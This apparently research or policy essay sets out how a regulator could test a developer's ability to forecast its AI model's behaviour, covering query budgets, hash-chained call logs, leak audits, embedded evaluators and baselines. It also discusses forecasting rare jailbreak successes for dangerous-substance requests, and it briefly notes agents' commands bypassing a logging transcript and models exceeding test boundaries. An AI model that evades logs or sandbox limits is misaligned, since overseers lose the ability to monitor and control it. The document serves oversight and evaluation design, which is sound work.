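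A company could not get a forecast such as "the assistant never helps with hospital servers" from queries alone, which might make it attractive to a regulator. But the regulator can't confirm the forecast either, because it too can run only finitely many tests. One failure would disprove the forecast, but if the regulator finds none, it can't tell whether the forecast is correct or the tests missed a failure. The regulator can fully check forecasts about named test inputs by running every input.

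### Rare behaviour

Some forecasts concern how bad the worst input will be in a sample much larger than the one queried, which falls between estimating an overall rate and making a claim about every input. Jones and colleagues showed that a limited number of queries can support this kind of extrapolation. For example, they wanted to know whether any of 100,000 attempts to extract dangerous instructions would work, given 100 that had failed.

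A prompt that fails once might still succeed once in a thousand runs, so even a failed attempt carries information. For each prompt in a small sample, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of success, p, and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of prompts.

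On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 10 intrusion requests typically gets help once in 100,000 runs, and the worst of 100 gets help once in 1,000. The factor is then 0.6. The line predicts that the worst of 1,000 requests will get help in about 1.6 percent of runs, the worst of 10,000 in about 8 percent, and the worst of 100,000 in about 22 percent.

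Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, with prompts requesting instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. A factor of ten is imprecise, but the forecasts concerned prompts more dangerous than any in the sample.

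These forecasts tended to improve as the sample grew. On a second task, a tenfold increase in the sample mattered far less than the choice of method. Jones and colleagues forecast how often a prompt would lead the model to give a keyword from the instructions a probability above a set threshold, in cases where the sample contained too few such prompts to measure this directly. The typical forecast was off by a factor of about 7 with 100 prompts and about 6 with 1,000. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was off by a factor of about 2,000 with 100 prompts and 11,000 with 1,000.

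The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the sample. Jones and colleagues did not test a change of source, and they point out that attackers may adapt to the model. They also only made forecasts for samples up to a thousand times as large as the one they measured. The method doesn't identify what makes a prompt dangerous, so a company could use it without understanding its assistant. A regulator that asks for forecasts of rare failures should therefore use it as a baseline for the company's forecasts to beat.

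### Measuring accuracy at several budgets

The regulator's 200 free-text requests have no slots, so the regulator cannot calculate in advance how many queries a surrogate needs. It can instead measure how accuracy rises with the number of queries and report the whole curve. The company might submit forecasts after 0, 50, 100, 200 and 500 answers. Each round needs a new batch of test inputs, because once the company has seen a batch, it can aim its next queries at those inputs. The regulator should also withhold the results of earlier batches until the end.

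Scoring the company on a new batch in each round takes many test inputs. If the company gets about 80 percent right in each batch of 50, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 16 points between two batches. Batches of 200 reduce this to 8 points, but five rounds then require 1,000 test inputs. The regulator can use fewer by fitting a surrogate to the first 50, 100, 200 and 500 answers and scoring all the surrogate's forecasts on the same test inputs. This shows how the surrogate's accuracy changes with the number of answers, but not how the company's does.

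In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) measured curves of this kind for 91 AI agents that student teams had built for a competition in December 2025. The games were either bargaining games, in which two agents divided a sum of money, or negotiation games, in which a buyer and a seller agreed a price. The forecaster saw 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 of an agent's complete games, then predicted whether the agent would accept particular offers in its other games.

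The study compared two approaches. One gave the games to a large language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for a prediction. The other gave a statistical model the offers, the dialogue and the internal activations of a small language model that had read the game so far. The statistical model also learned from up to 3,000 decisions by 13 other AI agents. The table shows the full results for negotiation, with Gemma as the small language model. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

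| Games observed | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Statistical model with Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.738 |
| 2 | 0.684 | 0.782 |
| 4 | 0.684 | 0.794 |
| 8 | 0.713 | 0.792 |
| 16 | 0.785 | 0.826 |

In negotiation, the statistical model did well before it had seen the target agent play, because it had learned how other agents behave. In bargaining, it scored 0.831 after 16 games, almost the same as in negotiation, but no version scored above 0.67 before seeing any games. Observing games therefore helped much more in bargaining than in negotiation, a difference that a regulator would have missed if it saw only the scores after 16 games.

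It also matters whether queries are counted in games or decisions. The data contain about three accept-or-reject decisions per bargaining game and 1.3 per negotiation game, so 16 games supplied roughly 48 decisions in bargaining and 21 in negotiation.

Shapira and colleagues also ran a pilot on five agents of each type in which Gemini could reason before answering. In negotiation, its score fell from 0.700 with no games to 0.642 with 16 games. The drop may be due to chance because there were so few agents, and a curve from a small test can mislead a regulator for the same reason.

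Counting a surrogate's numbers is unreliable outside the form, as their treatment of text shows. They turned each round's dialogue into an embedding of 384 numbers, then compressed it to 5, which had worked slightly better than a larger set in early trials. A surrogate for free text may therefore need far fewer answers than the size of its embedding suggests.

Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) show in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* how much other models' answers can reduce the number of queries needed. They predicted a new model's overall score on a benchmark from its answers to a few of the questions. For each task, they had stored answers and overall scores from more than 90 other models. They placed the models on a map so that those with similar answers to the chosen questions were close together, then fitted a regression to predict overall score from position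 on the map. To make the test harder, they left out every model from the same family as the one they were predicting.

The table compares this method with using the new model's score on the questions it has answered. The figures are average errors, on a scale from 0 to 1, for LegalBench (legal reasoning tasks) and MATH (mathematics problems).

| Questions answered | LegalBench, own score only | LegalBench, with other models' answers | MATH, own score only | MATH, with other models' answers |
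|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.090 | 0.353 | 0.147 |
| 4 | 0.196 | 0.068 | 0.167 | 0.105 |
| 16 | 0.096 | 0.051 | 0.079 | 0.082 |
| 64 | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.070 |

On LegalBench, 16 questions combined with the other models' answers worked about as well as 64 questions without them. But most of the accuracy after one question came from the other models alone, since always predicting their average score gave an error of 0.093. On MATH, the other models' answers helped at first, but by 64 questions the model's own score was the better predictor.

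A company with records from several earlier assistants could similarly manage with fewer queries, so a low query limit does not guarantee that its forecasts reflect insight into the new assistant. Helm and colleagues note that when the method predicts by copying the score of the most similar model, it can't predict a score higher than those of all the models on file. A company that relied on records of its older assistants would have the same trouble with a new one that was much more capable or much more cautious.

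### Choosing queries in advance or as answers arrive

The regulator also has to decide whether the company must submit all its queries at once or may choose each one after seeing the earlier answers. This can matter a great deal for finding out how the assistant works, but it makes no difference for an additive surrogate, because the company can list its 71 questions in advance.

In the earlier example, the assistant helps only when three particular phrases occur together, which happens in about one in 3,375 random queries. After the first hit, a company that can choose its next queries changes each of the five slots in turn. Three of the changes bring back the refusal, which identifies the three phrases. With a fixed list of random questions, the company would have to wait for at least one more hit, which would take about 6,750 queries in total on average. Banning adaptive queries would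 therefore hinder a company testing an idea more than one fitting an additive surrogate.

Helm and colleagues chose their questions by drawing many random sets, checking how well each set predicted the scores of models they already had data on, and keeping the best one. This required no answers from the new model, so they could fix the list before querying it. With eight questions, the chosen set predicted better than the average random set, but the advantage shrank as the number of questions grew.

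Adaptive choice is also useful for deciding how often to repeat an input. A regulator might ask how likely the assistant is to help somebody who sends the same request 1,000 times. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, forecast the average of this quantity over many problems from a small number of samples. Their method gives each new sample to the problem that looks hardest and has had the fewest attempts. Easy problems need few samples because a user who can try 1,000 times will almost certainly succeed, whether a single attempt succeeds 25 or 75 percent of the time. For a related estimator, they derive the best allocation when the probabilities are known. It puts the most samples on problems where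 p is 1/(2k), or one success in 2,000 attempts when k is 1,000.

This sampling method clearly beat dividing the samples equally on artificial data with many easy problems and a few very hard ones. On real datasets, Kazdan and colleagues could not easily separate the benefit of the sampling from that of their improved statistical model. They also assume that each attempt is independent and that p stays fixed, which excludes a user who rewrites the request after each refusal.

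Adaptive logs make comparison harder for the regulator. Some statistical methods need the same number of samples for every input, and a surrogate fitted to one company's log may do better than one fitted to another's because the companies chose different questions. One compromise is to let the company submit its queries in five batches of 100. The company can then use earlier answers to plan each batch, and the regulator has time to check the batch against the exclusion rule before running it.

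### When the cap is too tight

Chan's warning about limits that nobody can meet also applies to the query budget. Suppose the company wants to test its belief that its assistant is more likely to help people who claim the owner's permission, by comparing answers to requests with and without the claim. If the claim raises the rate of help from 35 to 65 percent, the company needs about 40 sampled answers of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Each such experiment would take about 80 queries, so a budget of 50 would be too small for even one, while a budget of 500 would cover six.

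Smaller effects take many more queries to detect. To detect a rise from 45 to 55 percent, the company would need about 390 answers of each kind, or 780 in total, which exceeds its budget of 500. If the assistant's behaviour depends on many small effects, the company may understand it well in general but have too few queries to learn which effects matter most.

The regulator can find out how many queries a competent forecaster needs by running a trial on a practice model. It trains the model to follow a rule that the participants don't know, such as helping anybody who claims to have the system owner's permission, unless the system belongs to a hospital. It then gives several skilled teams different query budgets and notes the smallest budget at which most teams find the rule. A real assistant's behaviour will probably be less regular than the practice model's, so the regulator should treat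 this number as a minimum.

If a surrogate needs fewer queries than the skilled teams do, any budget small enough to stop the surrogate will also stop the teams. The regulator should then allow enough queries for the teams and rely on the exclusion rule to weaken the surrogate. Setting the budget too high is also easier to correct than setting it too low, because the regulator can later fit a surrogate to the recorded answers and see how much of the company's score it reproduces. With too low a budget, the regulator would have no record of the experiments the company could not run.

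## Recording every call and enforcing the rules

A query budget and an exclusion rule are of little use unless the regulator can find out which queries the company made. Chan expects the temptation to cheat to be strongest when a regulator tests a developer, as in the running case. The company also has reason to worry about the regulator, which could alter the test or the records afterwards. The arrangement should let each side check the other, and it could run in this order:

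1. The company hands over the exact version of the assistant that it wants to release. The regulator puts it behind a single access point, a server that passes on each request and returns the answer.
2. The regulator chooses the test inputs and publishes a sealed commitment to them, which lets the company check later that they haven't changed.
3. The company makes its queries, and the server logs each one.
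4. The regulator closes the access point and reveals the test inputs.
5. The company lodges its predictions.
6. The regulator runs the test inputs, grades the answers and only then opens the predictions.
7. The regulator audits the log.

### One access point and one shared budget

If the forecasting team could reach the assistant by several routes, the regulator would have to merge several records and could never be sure it had them all. Each person or AI agent on the team should have separate credentials, so the regulator can trace each query to whoever made it, but they should all share a single allowance of 500 queries.

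Entrants can evade a per-account limit by opening more accounts, as the ImageNet competition found in 2015. Entrants wrote software to recognise objects in photographs, and at most twice a week they could submit results to a test server that scored them against hidden answers. ImageNet (2015) told entrants that a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. Two a week would have come to about 48. In one five-day period in March, the team made more than 40. If these were spread evenly over 30 accounts, each account made fewer than two, so a server that counted submissions by account would not have detected a violation.

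The ImageNet organisers explained that, with extra submissions, a team can enter many nearly identical systems and keep whichever happens to score best, and can use the test scores to decide what to work on next. According to their first announcement, the team had created the additional accounts itself. The regulator should therefore issue all credentials itself, to named people, and count queries by team.

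### What each entry should contain

Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), already records much of what the regulator needs. The table compares an adequate log entry with the fields listed in *inspect_ai.event*, part of Inspect's documentation.

| Field | Failure it prevents | What Inspect records |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The company claims that a late query came before the reveal | Time of each call |
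| Caller | A team splits its queries among accounts | No field for the caller |
| Model version | The company queries one version and releases another | Model name |
| Full input | A test input sits earlier in the conversation | All the messages sent |
| Settings | A call obtains more information than the rules allow | Settings for each call |
| Output | Nobody can check later what the company learned | The model's output |
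| Refusals | The company learns from refusals that nobody counted | Output of the call, with an optional warning |

The regulator could enter the caller's name in the general notes that Inspect attaches to each run. The log should also identify the exact file of weights, because a company can change a model without renaming it, so the model's name alone may not show which version was called.

The regulator should log both when the assistant declines to help and when the server blocks a query under the exclusion rule. The assistant's refusal is an answer and uses up a query. A block can reveal where a sealed test input lies.

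UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail, unless the user switches on full recording. This default suits researchers who want to save storage, but a regulator settling a dispute over a particular query would want its raw record. Inspect also keeps request numbers from several model providers, which an auditor could compare with the providers' own records.

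The log can still miss calls. UK AISI's release notes for Inspect list a fix for a bug that let AI agents' commands bypass the transcript. Before the evaluation, the regulator should send a known number of trial calls by every route it can think of and check that the log records them all. If the forecaster is an AI system, the regulator must also test its isolation, because OpenAI (2026) reported that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests run by two outside testers.

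### Making changes to the log visible

Someone could still edit a complete log. Users of Inspect, for example, can rewrite their logs. When they correct a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the old value and records who changed it, but the documentation describes no safeguard that would expose changes made another way.

A chain of hashes would. A hash function turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. For a standard function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. The server calculates a code for each log entry from the entry and the previous code:

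code 137 = H(code 136, entry 137)

If somebody later changes entry 137, code 137 no longer matches, and neither does any later code up to 500.

But a person who can edit the log can also recalculate the codes. The regulator should therefore send the latest code to the company and to an outside auditor at the end of each day. If anyone then altered an earlier entry, the recalculated codes would not match the ones the company and the auditor hold. The server can also attach the entry number and code to each answer as a receipt. If the regulator deleted a query or invented one, the company could use its receipts to prove it.

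### Sealing the test and the predictions

The log shows the regulator what the company has and hasn't tried. A regulator could use it to hurt the company by aiming test inputs at the gaps, or to help it by avoiding them. To prevent this, the regulator combines the test inputs with a long random number, hashes the result and publishes the hash before the company's first query. When the regulator later reveals the inputs and the random number, the company recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the published one, which confirms that the test hasn't changed.

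The random number keeps the company from guessing the inputs before the regulator reveals them. Suppose the regulator publishes a separate code for each of the 50 inputs from the five-slot form so that it can reveal them in batches. Without random numbers, the company could hash all 759,375 possible questions on a laptop within seconds and see which codes matched.

The same method can record which version of the assistant the company had to forecast. The regulator publishes a hash of the weights at the start, and anyone who later has access to the released model's weights can check that it is the same version.

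The company should submit its predictions before the regulator runs the test, so it can't adjust them to the results. It can submit them as a hash too, with its own random number, and reveal them after grading. This helps with the 200 free-text requests, where someone has to judge whether each answer counts as usable help. A grader who knew the company had predicted "no" might judge a borderline answer differently.

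### Auditing the distances

Once the company has used its queries, the regulator can look for signs that it aimed them at the test. With 500 queries and 50 test inputs on the five-slot form, there are 25,000 distances to calculate. If the company chose its questions at random, the expected number of pairs within one slot is

25,000 × 71/759,375 ≈ 2.3

A count of eight or more would occur by chance about 0.3 percent of the time, so eight would justify asking the company for an explanation. A count of 30 would practically never occur by chance, so if the test inputs were still sealed, it would suggest that somebody had leaked them. If the company already had the inputs and the rule forbade queries within one slot, each of the 30 would be a breach, and the regulator would not need the calculation.

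An honest company might not choose its questions at random, however. Suppose it picks seven questions and tries all 70 neighbours of each, to see what every phrase does. That takes 497 queries, and if it picked the seven at random, the expected number of close pairs is still about 2.3. But there is about a 3 percent chance that one of the seven lies exactly one slot from a test input, and that question and its neighbours would then supply 15 close pairs on their own. The regulator should therefore also count how many different test inputs have a close query, because an ordinary experiment could produce 15 close queries around one test input but could not plausibly produce 30 spread over 25 test inputs.

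A control set gives a fairer comparison. The regulator draws 100 questions, randomly picks 50 for the test and keeps the other 50 secret as the control set. If a company doesn't know which questions are which, its queries should be similar to questions from each set about equally often, however it experiments. If 30 of its queries are similar to test questions and only two are similar to control questions, it probably knew what was in the test.

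This also works for free text, where no formula gives the number of close pairs to expect by chance. The regulator could write 400 requests, randomly choose 200 for the test and keep the rest as controls, then compare the company's queries with all 400. Embeddings and a language-model judge will flag some harmless pairs, but they should do so about as often for the control requests as for the test requests.

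### Responding to a breach

The regulator should publish its penalties before the evaluation and match them to how much of the score it can still trust. Suppose the company predicts 170 of the 200 free-text requests correctly, and the audit finds forbidden queries that closely resembled 20 of those requests, all of which the company got right. The assistant refused 14 of the 20, so a forecaster that always wrote "no" would have got 14 right.

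| Response | Correct predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the breach | 170 of 200 | 85% |
| Drop the 20 requests | 150 of 180 | 83% |
| Replace the 20 predictions with "no" | 164 of 200 | 82% |
| Count the 20 predictions as wrong | 150 of 200 | 75% |

Dropping the affected requests is reasonable after a few accidental breaches. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* describes how an Inspect user can mark an item as invalid, with a name and an optional reason, without deleting it. But a company that knew breaches led to dropped requests could remove a request it found hard by querying the model with a similar one.

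Rescoring makes this less attractive. Replacing the predictions with "no" stops the company from using what it learned from the forbidden answers, though "no" could still be right where the company's own prediction would have been wrong. Counting the predictions as wrong removes any benefit, but is harsh on a company that made an honest mistake. If the company lodged predictions before the breach, the regulator could score those instead.

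The regulator should void the whole result if it finds secret accounts, an altered log or a model that doesn't match the published hash. In any of these cases, it doesn't know what else the company saw, so it can't work out which predictions to correct.

The ImageNet organisers told Baidu's team that its results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked it not to submit again for 12 months. They did not try to correct the score, and they were also concerned about any later entry that built on those results. The team's leader, Ren Wu, signed a message apologising for what the team called a mistake. But AIwire (2015) reported that Baidu let Wu go after an internal inquiry, and that he then denied breaking any rules and called the allegation of cheating "completely baseless". A regulator can avoid some of this dispute by having each member of a forecasting team sign the rules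 on accounts and budgets before receiving credentials.

### When the company has its own copy

None of these records help if the company runs its own copy of the assistant, because the regulator's server will not record those runs. An audit of the log would then cover only the calls the company chose to make through that server.

The five-slot form offers no protection here. Asking all 759,375 questions would take roughly 23 million tokens of input, a small job for a company that runs a chat assistant. If the company knew the form in advance, it could record every answer before the evaluation began. The regulator has four main ways to make this harder:

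| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Newly written test inputs | Running the test inputs before the reveal | Running them afterwards |
| Supervised premises | Running them between the reveal and the predictions | Earlier runs on similar inputs |
| Outside custody of the final version | Any unlogged run of that version | Runs of earlier versions |
| Signed declarations | Nothing directly, though they make cheating riskier | Any breach that nobody discovers |

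Newly written inputs must be hard to guess, so the regulator needs phrases or situations that it has never disclosed. New combinations of known phrases are not enough, because the company may already have run them all. If a developer has the model's weights, the regulator should also keep the form of the inputs secret.

The regulator can supplement call records with supervised premises, which resemble the controlled environment that Chan proposes. Forecasters arrive before the test inputs are revealed, leave their phones and computers outside, and stay until they have submitted their predictions. The regulator supplies computers with the query log and ordinary analysis software, but no copy of the assistant and no outside connection. Colleagues at the company can still run the assistant, but they don't know the test inputs and can't send in answers. Supervision doesn't prevent private use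 of the assistant in the months beforehand, and the regulator must allow enough time for careful forecasts.

Outside custody is stricter, but it is difficult to arrange because a developer normally has copies of whatever it trains. The developer could prepare the last stage of training and let an independent custodian run it on separate machines. The developer would then know how the custodian had made the final version but could not have tried it. However, it would still have the version from just before that stage, which might behave almost identically. The custodian would also need very good security, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without safeguards.

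Signed declarations are the cheapest measure and the weakest on their own. The forecasters and the people who manage the company's computers would sign the list of earlier queries that the model clause requires, and promise that nobody had run the test inputs. A false declaration could carry a legal penalty, and an employee who knew about a breach would have a specific false statement to report.

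For most evaluations, the best practical choice is probably new test inputs with supervised premises, plus declarations to cover the period before the reveal. The regulator could reserve outside custody for models that would be especially dangerous to release.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider with access to the company's internal systems could check a declaration against the company's records of model runs. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and by late November both had begun doing so, on different terms.

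On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started receiving "employee-like access". According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators start with less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

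The first report under this arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out three weeks later. The evaluators said they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers. A finding that a company had secretly run test inputs would be easier to publish, because it would not have to reveal how the model works.

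On 16 November, OpenAI announced its pilot with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering assessors source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of its models, depending on what each evaluation needs.

Critics said this fell short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that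 it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

One of Apollo's conditions would matter a lot in a prediction evaluation. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* as saying that it can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Suppose an employee told an assessor on these terms that a colleague had run the test inputs overnight. Unless the company confirmed this, the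 assessor would need to find the run in the company's records before reporting it, and could otherwise report only that the company had declined to confirm a statement.

The companies also choose their evaluators and have negotiated over publication rights. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters report that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

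The assignments made public so far cover topics like alignment, safeguards and the speed of AI research, not whether a developer can predict its model. A regulator that wanted an embedded evaluator to police a prediction evaluation would have to ask for more specific rights: to read the records of every machine that can run the assistant, to interview any employee in private, and to report an undeclared run without the company's consent.

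## Checking whether a good score reflects understanding

A clean query log shows that the company kept to the rules, but not how it made its predictions. The company that got 170 of the 200 free-text requests right could have interpolated between the answers it was allowed to see, or guessed what any cautious assistant would do. To measure how accurate such methods are, the regulator can make its own predictions with several simple methods, called baselines, and compare their errors with the company's.

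### Five baselines

The regulator runs the baselines after the company has lodged its predictions. Four of them use the company's own query log, together with the results of the 500 original requests and any other earlier queries the company declared. The fifth doesn't use the log at all. The results might look like this:

| Baseline | What it uses | Correct predictions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
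| Average | The most common result in the log, which is "no" | 140 |
| Nearest answer | The result of the most similar logged request | 146 |
| Fitted surrogate | A statistical model fitted to all the logged results | 154 |
| Language model with the log | The test request and the logged requests most similar to it | 162 |
| Language model without the log | The test request alone | 150 |

The last baseline measures how well a forecaster could do using common sense. The regulator gives a language model the test request and asks whether a typical assistant would provide usable help. This model must not be the company's assistant or a copy of it, because either might reveal the test answer.

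The regulator then calculates the company's skill against each baseline:

skill = 1 − (company's errors / baseline's errors)

Skill is 1 if the company makes no errors, 0 if it makes as many as the baseline, and negative if it makes more. The company made 30 errors, and always predicting "no" gives 60, so the company's skill against that baseline is 0.5. Its skill is only 0.21 against the language model with the log, which made 38 errors. The regulator should use the lower figure, because anyone with the log and a language model could have got 162 predictions right. For probability forecasts, the same formula works with mean squared error or KL divergence in place of the number of errors.

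Choosing the best of five baselines after seeing the results is slightly unfair to the company, because that baseline may have scored highest by luck. The regulator should therefore publish all five scores.

The choice of language model can greatly change the result. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment with pairs of similar questions, Qwen3-32B forecast the second answer correctly 65.0 percent of the time without an explanation, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 79.4 percent of the time. A forecaster with 85 percent accuracy on those questions would have a skill of 0.57 against Qwen but only 0.27 against Gemini. The regulator should use the strongest model it can get, and one at least as strong as any the company used.

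Perfect skill may also be impossible, because the assistant can answer the same request differently from one run to the next. Mayne and colleagues ran two target models repeatedly to estimate how well a forecaster would do if it always predicted the most likely answer. It would have avoided 78 percent of the errors made by forecasters without explanations for Qwen3-32B, and 91 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The regulator can estimate this limit by running each test request ten times. If a forecaster that always predicted the most likely answer would still get 10 of the 200 wrong, the highest possible skill against the best baseline is 1 − 10/38, or 0.74.

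### Skill by distance from the nearest query

A single skill figure may not show where the company's advantage lies. The regulator should therefore group the test requests by their distance from the nearest query in the log, using the same distance measure as the exclusion rule, and calculate skill separately for each group.

Suppose Company A and Company B are tested on their own assistants with the same 200 requests. Each gets 170 right, and the best baseline happens to make the same errors in both cases:

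| Distance from nearest query | Requests | Baseline's errors | Company A's errors | Company A's skill | Company B's errors | Company B's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 80 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.00 |
| Middle | 60 | 12 | 8 | 0.33 | 10 | 0.17 |
| Far | 60 | 18 | 18 | 0.00 | 12 | 0.33 |
| All | 200 | 38 | 30 | 0.21 | 30 | 0.21 |

Company A's advantage over the baseline disappears as requests become less like its queries. It may interpolate better than the regulator does, or it may have noticed patterns that hold only for familiar requests. Either way, the regulator has no reason to rely on its forecasts about unfamiliar ones. Company B does no better than the baseline on requests close to its queries, where the baseline already does well, but it beats the baseline on requests far from them. The regulator would expect this result from a company that knows why its assistant gives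 way.

However, these groups are too small for a firm conclusion. Suppose Company B and the baseline disagree on 18 of the 60 far requests, and Company B is right on 12 of them. If each were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, Company B would do at least this well about 12 percent of the time. With 240 far requests and the same proportions, the chance would fall to about 0.3 percent. A regulator that cares most about unfamiliar requests should therefore use them for most of its test inputs.

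A company could also predict well far from its logged queries by secretly running the test inputs, because the regulator can measure distance only from queries it knows about. The company's accuracy would then probably be close to the ceiling at every distance, whereas even a good theory is likely to work less well on unfamiliar requests. The regulator should treat a nearly perfect score that doesn't vary with distance as a reason to look for unlogged runs.

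The company may also have relied on what it knew about an earlier release. The regulator can check this by running the earlier release on the test inputs, after the company submits its predictions, and using the answers as a sixth baseline. If the company's predictions are no more accurate than this baseline, it has shown that it knows the old assistant but not that it knows what has changed in the new one.

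### Predicting the task instead of the model

In a third pattern, a company does about as well as the language model without the log, both near its queries and far from them. The company has probably predicted what a sensible assistant would do, without knowing much about its own assistant. Experiments on text classifiers, which sort texts into categories, show how well this can work.

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure for measuring whether explanations of a classifier help someone predict its output. A language model, called the simulator, acts as the forecaster. It first reads a description of the task, then sees examples with the classifier's predictions, and then predicts the classifier's output on new texts. It may receive explanations in the first two stages but never in the last, where they could reveal the answer. As a baseline, the researchers gave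 simulators the same prompts without the explanations. They ran 24,560 combinations of settings on a small commercial model for about $7, so cost should not stop a regulator from running baselines.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, then tested how well simulators did with very little information. In one condition, the simulator saw the task description and the category names, such as "dentist", "physician" and "surgeon" for short biographies, but none of the classifier's predictions. The researchers had balanced the test so that the classifier was right on half the texts. A simulator that always gave the correct category would therefore score 0.5. On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7.

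To reach a score of 0.7, a simulator has to predict at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes. The simulators did this without having seen any of those mistakes, presumably because a text that misleads one model often misleads another. A regulator should therefore be careful about giving a company credit for predicting its assistant's surprising failures, since another language model might have predicted them too.

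Adding examples and explanations changed the predictions little. Explanations gave small gains with three of the four simulators but lowered the scores of the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. On the biographies, one explanation method linked the category "dentist" to words like "dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed words that counted against the category, like "professor" and "scholarship". Simulators averaged 0.712 with both methods. Telling a simulator explicitly to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score. Explanations helped most where the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues conclude that the simulators mainly solved the task themselves, but don't claim to have proved that the explanations went unused. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did no reasoning before answering, so larger models might make better use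 of explanations.

One remedy is to hide the category names behind labels such as "Class_0", so that the simulator has to learn from the examples what each label means, but an explanation can reveal the hidden names. Poché and colleagues showed this with a deliberately useless method that explains each prediction by naming the category. The name doesn't explain why the classifier chose that category, yet the method beat every genuine method of the same type once the labels were hidden. The same could happen on the five-slot form if the regulator replaced "a hospital server" with "system 7". Any document that revealed what system 7 was would let the forecaster rely on common sense again.

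They recommend including more of the classifier's errors in the test, and using tasks that a language model cannot easily solve from what it already knows. In the running example, the regulator could ask several language models what a typical assistant would do with each candidate request, and keep the requests on which the models disagree. The regulator can do this without running the company's assistant before the predictions are in.

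The regulator can also look at the requests on which the company and the language model without the log disagreed. Suppose there were 40 of these, and the company was right on 30. The language model was wrong on a quarter of all requests, so a company that disagreed with it at random would have been right on only about 10 of the 40. Being right on 30 is strong evidence that the company knew something particular to its assistant. The company may have learned this by interpolating from the log, so the regulator should repeat the comparison with the baselines that use the log.

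### Testing the company's explanation

The regulator can also test the company's reasons separately from its predictions. Before the reveal, the company writes a short account of what makes its assistant help or refuse. The regulator gives this account to the language model that already has the log and checks whether the language model's predictions improve. If they do, the account contains useful information that the language model had not extracted from the log.

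Several studies from 2026, including one by Mayne and colleagues, use a similar design with explanations written by the target models themselves. The forecaster again sees one answer and predicts another, first without the explanation and then with it. The gains from adding the explanation vary widely.

Across Mayne and colleagues' 18 target models, explanations raised forecasters' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, removing 11 to 37 percent of the errors the same forecasters made without them. On average, explanations removed 43 percent of errors on questions about diabetes but only 6 percent on moral dilemmas. One model's explanations, those of Gemma 3 12B, increased errors on the dilemmas by 30 percent. For about 6 to 15 percent of explanations, depending on the target model, all five forecasters made the wrong prediction.

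Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes/no questions that require some factual reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They changed the questions in several ways, such as replacing a key word or turning "all" into "some". Explanations raised a weaker forecasting model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. Part of this gain may be due to the scoring. On one type of question, the weaker forecaster was right only 40.5 percent of the time before it saw an explanation, which is worse than chance, probably because it could decline to guess. A regulator should require a prediction for every test input, so that a forecaster can't improve its score just by guessing more often.

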